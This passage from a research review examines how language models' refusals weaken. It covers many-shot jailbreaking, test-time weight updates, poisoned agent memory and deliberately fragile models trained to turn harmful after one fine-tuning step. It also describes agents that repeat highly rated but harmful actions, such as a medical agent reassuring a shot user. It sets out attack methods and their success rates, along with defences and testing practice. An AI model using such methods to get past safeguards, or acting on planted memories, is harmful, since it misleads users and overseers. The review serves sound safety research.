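With four examples or fewer, every rate was below 1%. With 205, all four were still rising.

Other behaviour changed after fewer examples. After about 8, Claude 2.0 responded to ordinary questions with insults more than half the time, and after 256 it did so more than 90% of the time. On yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the harmful answer nearly every time after about 128 examples. Picking the wrong one of two words is a much smaller failure than explaining how to commit a crime, so the table is the better guide to the danger.

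Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best attack HarmBench's developers had tried on that model. Rewording the examples with other known jailbreaks raised the rate to about 40%.

The topics of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the target request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Training on examples seems to generalize more widely than putting them in the prompt, since pairs from a single category were usually enough in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

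### The power law, worked once

Anil and colleagues found that the attack strengthens in a regular way. If n is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer follows

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the overall level, α sets how fast the quantity falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that more examples can't remove. If K is zero, plotting the quantity against the number of examples on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, with C determining its height and α its slope.

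The paper shows fitted lines but doesn't print values for C and α. The rates for deceptive requests give a rough idea of them. Treat each rate as the probability of a harmful answer and set K to zero. At 32 examples the rate is 18.4%, and −log 0.184 is 1.70. At 128 examples it is 51.2%, which gives 0.67. Four times as many examples cut the quantity by a factor of 2.53, so

α = log 2.53 / log 4 ≈ 0.67 and C = 1.70 × 32^0.67 ≈ 17.3

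Each doubling of the number of examples then reduces the negative log-probability by 37%. The curve uses only the rates at 32 and 128 examples, so the other rows serve as a check on it.

| Examples | Measured rate | Rate from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 6% | 7% |
| 32 | 18% | 18% |
| 64 | 37% | 34% |
| 128 | 51% | 51% |
| 205 | 73% | 61% |

The curve fits the data well up to 128 examples and then falls below it. These constants are only illustrative, because Anil and colleagues fitted their law to the log-probabilities of particular written answers, not to the share of answers that comply.

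In practice, α matters much more than C. On this curve, an attacker needs about 120 examples to succeed half the time. Doubling C would raise that number to about 340, which fits easily in a modern context window, while halving α would raise it to about 15,000.

### Safety training moved the curve without flattening it

Anil and colleagues measured the power law as a model went through ordinary post-training, first supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. Both stages raised the line, making harmful answers less likely at any given number of examples, but neither reduced its slope.

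They then trained models directly against the attack. In one experiment, they used supervised training on harmless answers to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, then tested the model with up to 30. In another, they used reinforcement learning to penalise harmful answers to such prompts. In both, the line rose again but its slope stayed about the same. Supervised training did flatten the curve for harmless answers after harmless examples, because the model became so likely to give such answers that further harmless examples no longer helped. However, the model still learned from harmful examples in the prompt.

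The same distinction applies to weight updates. Safety training that only lowers a model's starting log-odds of complying makes an attacker take more steps. To stop the attack, the training would have to reduce how much each step raises those log-odds.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were generally more vulnerable, with a larger α and fewer examples needed to reach a given probability. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, however, α was the same at every size on tests of factual accuracy and school mathematics. Antonelli and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they updated the weights, with larger models taking more gradient steps to give way. Larger models may pick up patterns from their context more readily but change less after a small weight update. A provider can't assume that a model's size protects it against both many-shot jailbreaking and weight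 updates.

The law also held on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, with correct answers in place of harmful ones. Anil and colleagues suspect that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If so, removing the weakness could damage in-context learning, which people rely on.

They offer a simplified model of that machinery. One attention head gathers a summary vᵢ from each example and averages them:

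h = (1/n) Σ vᵢ

The rest of the network answers the request using h. With few examples the average is noisy, but as n grows it settles on a stable description of the task. The expected success rate then approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. In this picture, further examples only make the description more precise, whereas each gradient step adds to the change made by the steps before it.

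### Newer models, and where a defence goes in the prompt

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on more recent models. They also tested Crescendo, an attack in which a conversation escalates step by step, much like the ones Feng and colleagues used to study updates during a chat. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. The last column gives the many-shot rates after the team added one fixed example of a refused request to the end of every prompt.

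| Model | Many-shot | Gradual escalation | Many-shot, refusal added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 77.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 48.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 4.2% |

The paper does not make clear how many examples produced the many-shot figures. It labels them as results for 32 examples, but its text gives the same Llama figure for 64 examples and the same Qwen figure for 256. At 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 12.1%.

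Many-shot jailbreaking was therefore far less effective against these larger models than against Claude 2.0, though adding examples still made it more effective. Gradual escalation remained effective, and on a second set of requests it succeeded every time against GPT-4o. An attacker limited to text would have done better with a gradually escalating conversation than with a long list of examples. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not hold for current ones.

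Anil and colleagues compared two defences against a 205-example attack. Placing 20 refused requests before the attack cut its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing warnings both before and after it cut the rate to 2%. Those defences differed in content as well as position. Chen and colleagues tested position alone by moving their single refused request within attacks on Llama. The attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refused request at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end.

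The added refusal had little effect on ordinary work. Llama's refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. MUSE, a method that retrains the model on safety data, reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks only to 25.0% and raised the same refusal rates to 28.0% and 17.0%. However, an attacker who knew about the fixed example could write a prompt to get around it.

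*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) attributes the weakness to limits in how current architectures process long contexts, and calls for safety mechanisms that account for position. Length probably contributes, but it can't fully explain the results for Claude 2.0, because prompts full of examples about discrimination failed while prompts with the same number of mixed examples succeeded.

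### Is reading an example like training on it?

If reading an example has the same effect as a gradient step on it, many-shot jailbreaking is a kind of test-time training, and results about one should carry over to the other. In a simplified setting the two are identical. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made the case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). If a linear model starts from weights of zero and takes one gradient step on the squared error over examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, its prediction for a new input x is

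η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Linear attention computes the same sum, with x as the query, xᵢ as the keys and yᵢ as the values. Sun and colleagues proved this equivalence for their fast-weight layers. However, large language models mostly use non-linear attention, and a harmful dialogue is very different from a regression problem.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) treat more general attention layers in *Learning without training*. Let a(x) be the attention layer's output for a request alone, a(C, x) its output when the context C comes first, and W the table of weights that reads this output. The context then has the same effect on the next step as removing it and changing W by

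ΔW = W [a(C, x) − a(x)] a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a(x) confirms this, since the length of a(x) cancels and leaves W [a(C, x) − a(x)], exactly what the context added. The change has rank one, like the edit Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusals. Taking the context one token at a time produces a series of such changes, which resembles a series of small training steps.

The identity is exact, but it holds for any context, including gibberish, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned anything from harmful examples. The change also depends on the request, whereas an adapter applies the same change to every request. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, a(x) is (1, 0) and a(C, x) is (1, 1). Then ΔW is [0, 0; 1, 0], with the semicolon separating rows. For a second request whose a(x) is (0, 1), this ΔW has no effect, however strongly the same context affects that request.

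Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a model that has read harmful examples is equivalent to one fine-tuned on them. They placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's activations at the request's last token. As the number of examples grew, the activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Cao and colleagues saw a similar movement in the activations just before the answer begins.

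Their proof is much weaker than their measurements. It defines the effect of the context as a gradient step and then derives how that step would change the activations, so it assumes the equivalence it is meant to establish. It also averages the gradients over the examples, so with a fixed learning rate, a hundred similar examples would move the model no further than one. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the drift grows.

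Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi raised the main objection in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They pointed out that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples, and that the hand-built weights in the theory don't resemble those of real language models. They then compared reading examples with training on them in LLaMA-7B, an ordinary pretrained model. The two processes changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and the order of the examples affected them differently.

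Work on refusals also suggests that the order of text matters more when a model reads it than when the model trains on it. Shuffling the messages in Feng and colleagues' conversations weakened the effect of the conversation itself much more than it weakened the extra damage from updating the weights. Moving the refused request in Chen and colleagues' prompt from the start to the middle changed the success rate by more than 15 points.

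Text in the context window and weight updates can therefore change a model's behavior in similar ways, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as one process. A model's resistance to many-shot prompts is a poor guide to how well its safety training will survive weight updates.

### The same five pairs, read or trained on

Antonelli and colleagues put five example pairs into the conversation as earlier turns, with the weights fixed, and compared the results with those from training an adapter on five such pairs. They measured both using ASR@10 on 50 harmful requests.

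| Model | No examples | Five pairs in the prompt | One training step | Five training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 42% | 24% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 0% | 10% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 34% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Average | 4% | 10.9% | 42.9% | 94.9% |

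Two models account for all of the 10.9%. The other five never complied when the examples were in their prompts, though four of them had occasionally complied without the examples. After five training steps, every model complied at least once with most of the requests.

Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the refusals break because the weights change, not because the context contains harmful examples. That is right for five pairs and five steps, but the gap between the two methods depends on the number of steps. After one step, three of the seven models did no worse than they had with the pairs in the prompt, and Gemma did considerably better.

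Five examples are also far too few to test how much a prompt can erode safety training. Claude 2.0 complied with at most about 1% of requests after eight examples, and with 39% to 73% after 205. A many-shot attack on Antonelli and colleagues' models might have come much closer to matching the effect of the trained adapters, at least on models with long enough context windows.

The pairs were also better suited to training than to use as examples in a prompt. Each answer was only a willing opening of 10 to 20 tokens, whereas Anil and colleagues' examples contained full harmful answers. A model that copied the pattern in its prompt would write a short opening and stop, and Antonelli and colleagues' check for real content would not count that as a success. The training runs were set up to avoid teaching the model to stop there. Antonelli and colleagues describe the five resistant models as refusing,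 so the short answers probably don't explain those models' zero success rates, but they may have lowered the rates for Gemma and the smallest Qwen.

A fairer test would use the same complete answers in both conditions and raise the number of pairs from five to several hundred. Training would probably still need less computation. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts used about 340 tokens per example, and the model has to process every example before it answers. Training on five short pairs for a few gradient steps had a larger effect with a tiny fraction of the text.

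### Notes that an agent writes for itself

A many-shot prompt lasts only until the conversation ends, but notes that an agent saves and rereads can persist as a weight update would, even though the weights are still the ones the developer tested.

Shao and colleagues measured how such notes affect refusals. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its earlier attempts, running on Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion weights. The agent worked through a benchmark of real software problems for three rounds. The team then asked it for harmful code while the distilled strategies were in its context.

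| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Neither | 0% | 25.0% |

The reported 45% fall in refusals is 45.0 percentage points, which is also about 45% in relative terms because the starting rate was close to 100%. The last row of the table follows from the other two. The fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm, because in more than half of the cases where the agent stopped refusing, it didn't produce a successful attack.

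This is still a large effect from notes about ordinary programming, and the model is far bigger than any whose weights were updated in the test-time training studies. The effect resembles the damage that Cao and colleagues often found after fine-tuning on harmless coding instructions. The experiment compares an agent with notes to one without, so the cause could be the advice the agent distilled or just a long stretch of coding text before the request. Ordinary programming advice of the same length would make a good control.

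Shao and colleagues also studied a subtler failure, in which an agent repeats whatever earned good feedback before. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new query. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings. GPT-5 made the fewest unsafe choices. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the rate measures how models respond to misleading memories, not how often real agents acquire them.

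Attackers can plant memories as well. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that needed only normal conversation with the agent, and one in which the attacker's only contact with the agent was through a web page it visited. The harmful instruction may take effect weeks later, in a session where nothing the user types looks suspicious. If several agents share a memory, the instruction can spread to all of them. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' adapters affected only the attacker's own session.

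Stored text has one clear advantage over changed weights because people can read, edit and delete it. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. Deletion works less well once an agent has built on a bad note. In another experiment, an agent repeatedly turned its past work into reusable skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of its lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all.

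The advantage shrinks further when a system saves the model's internal state after the model reads a text, to avoid processing the text again. Lin and colleagues cite a case where a model made different decisions when it used the saved state than when it reread the same visible text. In other experiments, compressing the state changed how often the model refused, even though it predicted the next token nearly as well as before. A provider that inspected only the text would miss both effects.

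## What tests before release can show about a model that will update

Most studies so far start from a model that refuses harmful requests, update it, and test it again. Developers usually test only before the update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing a model's answers before an update can't establish whether the model will stay safe afterwards, however many requests the test includes.

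### Two definitions and a theorem

Let O be a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request x and an answer y that the model must never give. A model f with weights θ has static alignment if

f(x; θ) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Post-update alignment also depends on V, the examples used for an update. One gradient step of size η on these examples produces weights θ′. The model has post-update alignment for V if f(x; θ′) ≠ y for every forbidden pair (x, y) and every step size η ≥ 0. A step size of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so a model with post-update alignment also has static alignment.

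The theorem shows that, under mild mathematical conditions, a network that stays aligned after the update has a twin that gives the same answer to every possible input before the update but a forbidden answer after one step on V. No test can tell the two apart from these initial answers alone, even with unlimited questions. This holds for any V, including harmless examples unrelated to the forbidden pairs.

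### One pair of weights

Two tiny models show how this can happen. Each multiplies its input by two weights:

f(x) = w₁ × w₂ × x

Model A has weights of 1 and 1, and Model B has weights of 10 and 0.1. Each model's weights multiply to 1, so the models give identical answers to every input.

In a gradient step, each weight changes in proportion to the other:

w₁′ = w₁ − a w₂ and w₂′ = w₂ − a w₁

Here a is the product of the step size, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and the training input. The models give the same answers, so a is the same for both, say 0.01.

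| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Product before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.999 and 0 |
| Product after the step | 0.98 | 0 |

Model B's large weight causes a large change in its small weight, which drops to zero. If an output above 0.5 meant a refusal, Model A would still refuse an input of 1, but Model B would not.

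Bakman and colleagues do the same with tables of weights. They replace two neighbouring tables, W₂ and W₁, with W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁, where A is an invertible table (the number 10 in the example). A cancels out of every answer but not out of the gradients. They prove that, for any forbidden output, some choice of A makes the model produce it after one update step. The proof covers a simple network with a squared-error loss, in which only the last two tables update.

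The example also shows how strict the definition is. A step 100 times larger would reduce Model A's product to 0 as well. Almost any model will fail if the step is large enough, so a practical test should cover the step sizes that a service could take.

The theorem applies only to tests of answers from the original weights. Someone who could inspect the weights would immediately see the difference between Models A and B, although such a difference would be much harder to find among billions of weights. Someone who could run the update could test the updated model.

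### Models trained to fail after one step

To see whether language models can behave like Model B, the team made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to give safe answers with its current weights, but harmful answers with the weights it would have after one step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of answers to AdvBench requests that Llama Guard 3 judged safe. The fragile models had not been trained on these requests.

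| Data for the single step | Llama, original | Llama, fragile | Mistral, original | Mistral, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| School mathematics | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Llama looked about as safe as the original, and the fragile Mistral looked safer. One training step on harmless Alpaca instructions then removed most of their refusals. After 200 steps, the fragile Llama still gave safe answers only 18.5% of the time.

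The method also worked for other behaviours. The team trained another fragile Llama to lie after an update, and one step on the same Alpaca examples cut its accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9% to 6.2%. A third version revealed none of a set of supposedly forgotten facts before the update and all of them afterwards.

A step on mathematics left the fragile models mostly safe at the step size in the table. But the team also made a fragile Llama for a step ten times as large, and one such step on mathematics raised its average AdvBench score from 1.03 to 4.85, on a scale where 5 is the most harmful. A tester who tried only mathematics at the smaller step size would have passed a model that was very easy to make harmful.

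The experiment shows that a language model can fail this way. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that the failure arises in ordinary training, and their unmodified models are evidence against the extreme form. The original Llama's safety barely changed after one harmless step. The original Mistral's fell by up to seven points, a much milder change.

At the larger step size, the original Mistral's harm score rose from 1.62 to 4.24 after one step on Dolly. Some of that rise may come from a judge misscoring broken text rather than from Mistral refusing less, because the paper reports that Mistral's output broke down at this step size when the data was Alpaca.

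The risk is most realistic for a company that builds an updating service on open weights from a source it doesn't trust. *Watch your steps* (2025) treats hidden behaviour of this kind as an attack, in which behaviour such as unsolicited advertising is planted in a model before release and later activated by fine-tuning on ordinary data. The datasets that activated it included Alpaca and others on mathematics and programming.

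More thorough testing might expose the fragile language models because, unlike the twins in the theorem, they don't match the originals exactly. Bakman and colleagues argue that whoever trains the model can add any known benchmark to the safe half of the training data. A private set of test requests would be harder to prepare for, but their models passed tests made up of requests they had never trained on.

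They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide may grow in proportion to its width. To test this, they trained adapters on Llama-3.2-3B to hide random sequences of tokens that would appear only after an update. As the adapter's rank rose from 2 to 16, the number of sequences it could hide rose roughly in proportion. The experiment varied the adapter's size on a single model, though the abstract describes the result as growth with model scale. The experiment measures how much someone could hide and is no evidence that large models are naturally more fragile.

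### When a judge mistakes broken text for harm

Testing a model after an update avoids the theorem's limit, but the results are harder to measure because judges can misclassify broken text as harmful. The judge used by Antonelli and colleagues classified 50 empty or broken outputs as harmful, even though its instructions explicitly defined an agreeable opening without harmful content as safe.

Simple rules that checked for repetition, copied prompts and a narrow vocabulary caught 45 of the 50. They missed the other five, which were well-formatted answers with blanks where the content should have been. The second model, which the team used to check for real content, caught all 50.

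The first version of that check rejected some real answers as incomplete because the benchmark of human-labelled answers cuts them off after 150 tokens. This lowered accuracy on the original 300 answers from 91% to 86%. Telling the checking model to ignore the cut-off restored accuracy to 91%.

The judge's accuracy fell by 13 points when the team added the 50 broken outputs to the benchmark. The size of the fall depends on how many they added. With 100 equally misleading outputs, accuracy would have fallen to 68%. The fall therefore doesn't show how much broken text inflates attack success rates, although the paper's introduction presents it that way. The inflation in a real experiment depends on how often updating breaks the model, which varies with the training settings.

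Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found the same kind of error in ordinary fine-tuning (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They trained four small models on several tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often responded with a single letter or word. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless answers from one Qwen3 model as unsafe, so the model appeared less safe when it had become less able to answer.

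Safety tests can conflict even when a model's answers are coherent. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca, a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusals disagreed on how safety had changed, partly because they measure different things. For example, a model can respond to a dangerous question with a warning and no useful detail, which poses little danger but isn't a refusal.

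*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that changes in the type of attack, the model and the subject could together reduce a judge's accuracy to little better than chance. People labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample contained many difficult cases, and accuracy on all answers would probably be higher. But an attack success rate depends on the answers marked as harmful.

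Repeated sampling makes false alarms add up. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of its answers as harmful, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten answers is then

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

so ASR@10 would be about 18% for a perfectly safe model. A frozen control cancels this error only if the judge is equally unreliable before and after the update, and an update that changes the model's style could change the error rate too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful verdicts that people confirm. If a judge marks 30% of answers as harmful and people confirm 60% of those verdicts, the corrected rate is 18%. For an updated model, the human labels should come from that model's own answers.

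### What a sound test needs

Testers need a frozen control, a copy of the model whose weights do not update, to count how many requests changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way. These counts are more informative than a separate refusal rate for each model. When the model updates during a conversation, testers also need to test the updated weights without the earlier messages, as Feng and colleagues did, because the weights and the messages can each weaken refusals.

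The test should use the service's real update rule, including its learning rate, which weights it changes and how long it keeps the changes. Antonelli and colleagues chose settings that made an attack succeed, which helps find the worst case but is a poor way to estimate what an ordinary service would do. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by how well the trained model performs its task, which would rule out updates too damaging for any provider to want.

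The length of the test matters too. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) cites earlier advice to plot attack success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. A provider may fix the number of steps after each message, but if updates persist, the user controls the total by choosing how many messages to send, so a test of twelve messages shows little about a session of several hundred. Testers also need results from several points along the way, because damage can peak early. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes over the data and then declined.

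The update text should include both ordinary traffic and attempts to cause harm. The fragile models show that passing on one harmless dataset is weak evidence of passing on another, so the ordinary text should come from the service's real uses. Feng and colleagues ran their update rule on 400 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, to test a detector. They did not report whether the updates weakened refusals, but the same conversations would make a useful safety test. If none of 400 independent conversations caused a failure, the failure rate for similar conversations would probably be below 0.75%, because the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

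That bound would not apply to attackers, who look for the rare sequence of messages that works. Tests of such attacks should adapt each message to the model's replies rather than follow a script.

A control for the training process itself is also useful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, paired with the model's own answers. This did far less damage than training on the original answers. Since the questions and training method were the same, this suggests that the new text in the original answers was the main cause of the damage.

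Testers should repeat the update with different seeds, sample several answers per request each time, and report the average success rate alongside ASR@10. Fraser and colleagues found that, with the same data and settings, their Llama model could fulfill 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending only on the random seed and the sampling of answers. When they tested a single model repeatedly, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Researchers who train once and sample once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a dataset or a safeguard.

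Finally, the test should include harmless requests, especially ones that sound dangerous. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 of these. A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, and so would one that produces only gibberish, if broken answers count as safe. Testers can tell these cases apart by reporting rates of compliance, refusal and broken output for both harmful and harmless requests. They should also check that the update still improves performance on its intended task, since otherwise a provider would have no reason to run it.

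## Ways of keeping refusals intact, and how well they have worked

If tests show that updating weakens refusals, a provider can screen the text the model learns from, limit how the update changes the weights, start from a model trained to withstand updates, inspect the new weights before using them, or discard them soon afterwards. Researchers have tried most of these safeguards on ordinary fine-tuning, where a check can take minutes or hours. Far fewer experiments have tested them on updates that happen while a user waits.

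### Screening text before the model learns from it

Feng and colleagues tried the simplest safeguard, filtering user messages, on their twelve-turn attack conversations. They gave each of the first eleven user messages, without the rest of the conversation, to Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and ended the conversation at the first message it labelled unsafe. The guard flagged all 100 conversations before the final request, on average at turn 6.6.

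By then the chat model would have learned from five or six milder messages, but that matters little if the service ends the session and deletes the adapter. A gentler policy would skip the update on a flagged message but still answer it. The team didn't test that, but training the adapter on harmless text instead of the user's messages had left the average ASR@10 unchanged. Skipping updates can remove only the risk that learning adds, because the conversation would still influence the model as it does when the weights are fixed.

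Feng and colleagues did not report how often the guard flags harmless conversations, such as the 400 from WildChat that they used to test a detector. Even a low error rate would add up. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would end

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10%

of harmless conversations of this length. Guard models also differ a great deal. When the team compared possible judges on 200 model replies with human labels, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety caught every harmful reply but wrongly flagged 26 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 missed 46 and wrongly flagged 20.

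There is good reason to expect screening to work against this attack, because updates added much risk only when the training text was both harmful and on the subject of the final request, and a guard is most likely to recognise text that is openly harmful. However, the attack messages were written in advance without a guard in mind, and an attacker whose sessions kept ending could reword them. Screening also fails when the text that does the damage looks harmless, as with Kazdan and colleagues' examples, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Screening takes a moderate amount of computation, since the guard was as large as the biggest chat models in the experiment but only had to read each message and produce a short label.

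In test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Khattar and colleagues filtered the reward, giving none for a prompt unless the model's most common answer was a number, so that the model would learn only from the maths questions. The filter worked for Qwen2.5 0.5B when jailbreak prompts and maths questions were separate items in the training set. But without the filter, training on that mixture had made the model comply less often, so the filter protected its gains in mathematics rather than its refusals.

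The filter failed on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B when each prompt joined a harmful request to a maths question, because a response that answered both could still earn the reward. The team reports no results for the filter on ordinary instructions, which had raised the attack success rate (ASR) in all five models. The filter would probably block most rewards for those instructions, but the model could then learn only from tasks with numerical answers.

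### Replaying refusals during the update

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treated the loss of refusals as a case of it and tried the standard remedies. The most reliable was dark experience replay (DER). The provider stores some harmful requests, along with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token of a refusal. Each training step then minimises

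L_user(θ) + λ × average of ‖f(x; θ) − z‖²

Here L_user is the loss on the user's data, z holds the stored scores for a request x, f(x; θ) gives the current model's scores, and λ sets the strength of the reminder. Matching the scores preserves both the wording of the refusal and how strongly the model preferred to refuse.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2 7B after training on mathematics, film reviews and code, in that order.

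| Safeguard | Harmless data | Data with 10% harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% / 6.2% / 46.4% | 76.7% / 78.3% / 86.9% |
| Replaying refusals (DER) | 0.5% / 0.7% / 0.5% | 2.3% / 5.9% / 1.7% |
| Removing conflicting gradients (A-GEM) | 0.9% / 1.6% / 0.4% | 16.6% / 15.0% / 6.8% |
| Matching the original model's activations (LwF) | 2.7% / 2.1% / 4.3% | 2.7% / 2.1% / 4.3% |

When the training data was harmless, replay lowered the model's scores on the tasks it was learning by one to three points. When harmful answers made up 30% of the mathematics data, the attack success rate (ASR) with replay was only 4.8%. When they made up 10%, storing 50 requests instead of 250 raised the ASR from 2.3% to 3.5%. Replay also worked on a small Gemma model and on Mistral-7B, where it cut the ASR from 83.7% to 7.1%.

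The main drawback was excessive caution. After training on the mixed data, the models with replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models without a safeguard refused about 1% of these requests, but they also complied with most harmful ones, so 1% isn't a sensible target.

Learning without forgetting, a method that matches the original model's activations, needs no stored safety data and caused at most 3% of such refusals. But its attack success rate rose to 55.6% when harmful answers made up a fifth of the mathematics data. Its published rates in the table are also the same, to a tenth of a point, with and without harmful data on all three tasks, so one set may be a mistake.

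A chat service could add a stored refusal or two to every update. The extra training would roughly double the work for a single message, which seems manageable, but it's unclear whether it would help. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the adapter weakened refusals mainly for the request that the conversation was leading up to. Training on refusals of other requests might not preserve the refusal of that one.

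### Steering the update away from refusals

Another approach changes the update itself. A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) compares the gradient of the user's loss, g, with the gradient of the loss on stored refusals, g_safe. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps with the user's data would make the refusals less probable, so the method removes the conflicting part:

g_new = g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

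Suppose g_safe is (1, 0). A gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while (3, 4) is unchanged because a step along it helps the refusals too. The table shows that this was enough to preserve refusals when the model trained on harmless data, but not when the data included harmful answers. The method protects only the stored refusals, on average, and only for small steps, so it can't guarantee that the model will refuse other harmful requests.

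Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, protect several directions at once. They start with 500 safety examples, made up of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. They then find the directions in the adapter's weights to which those answers are most sensitive. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the sensitivity. If V is a table with these directions as its columns, the update becomes

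g_new = g − V Vᵀ g

This removes movement either way along the protected directions, so with (1, 0) protected, both gradients in the example would become (0, 4). The method relaxes the rule in layers that matter less for safety, and also penalises changes to the model's predictions on the safety examples. After training on each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and runs a short repair if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%.

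Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages the refusal rate with measures of truthfulness and lack of bias, so it isn't directly comparable to an attack success rate.

| Safeguard | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
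| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After training on three subjects, the model protected by SafeAnchor scored an average of 61.4 on them, compared with 62.7 for unprotected training. The protected model also refused 78.4% of harmful requests that contained optimised strings of extra tokens, compared with 31.2% without a safeguard. However, attackers might search for such strings more thoroughly than the team did.

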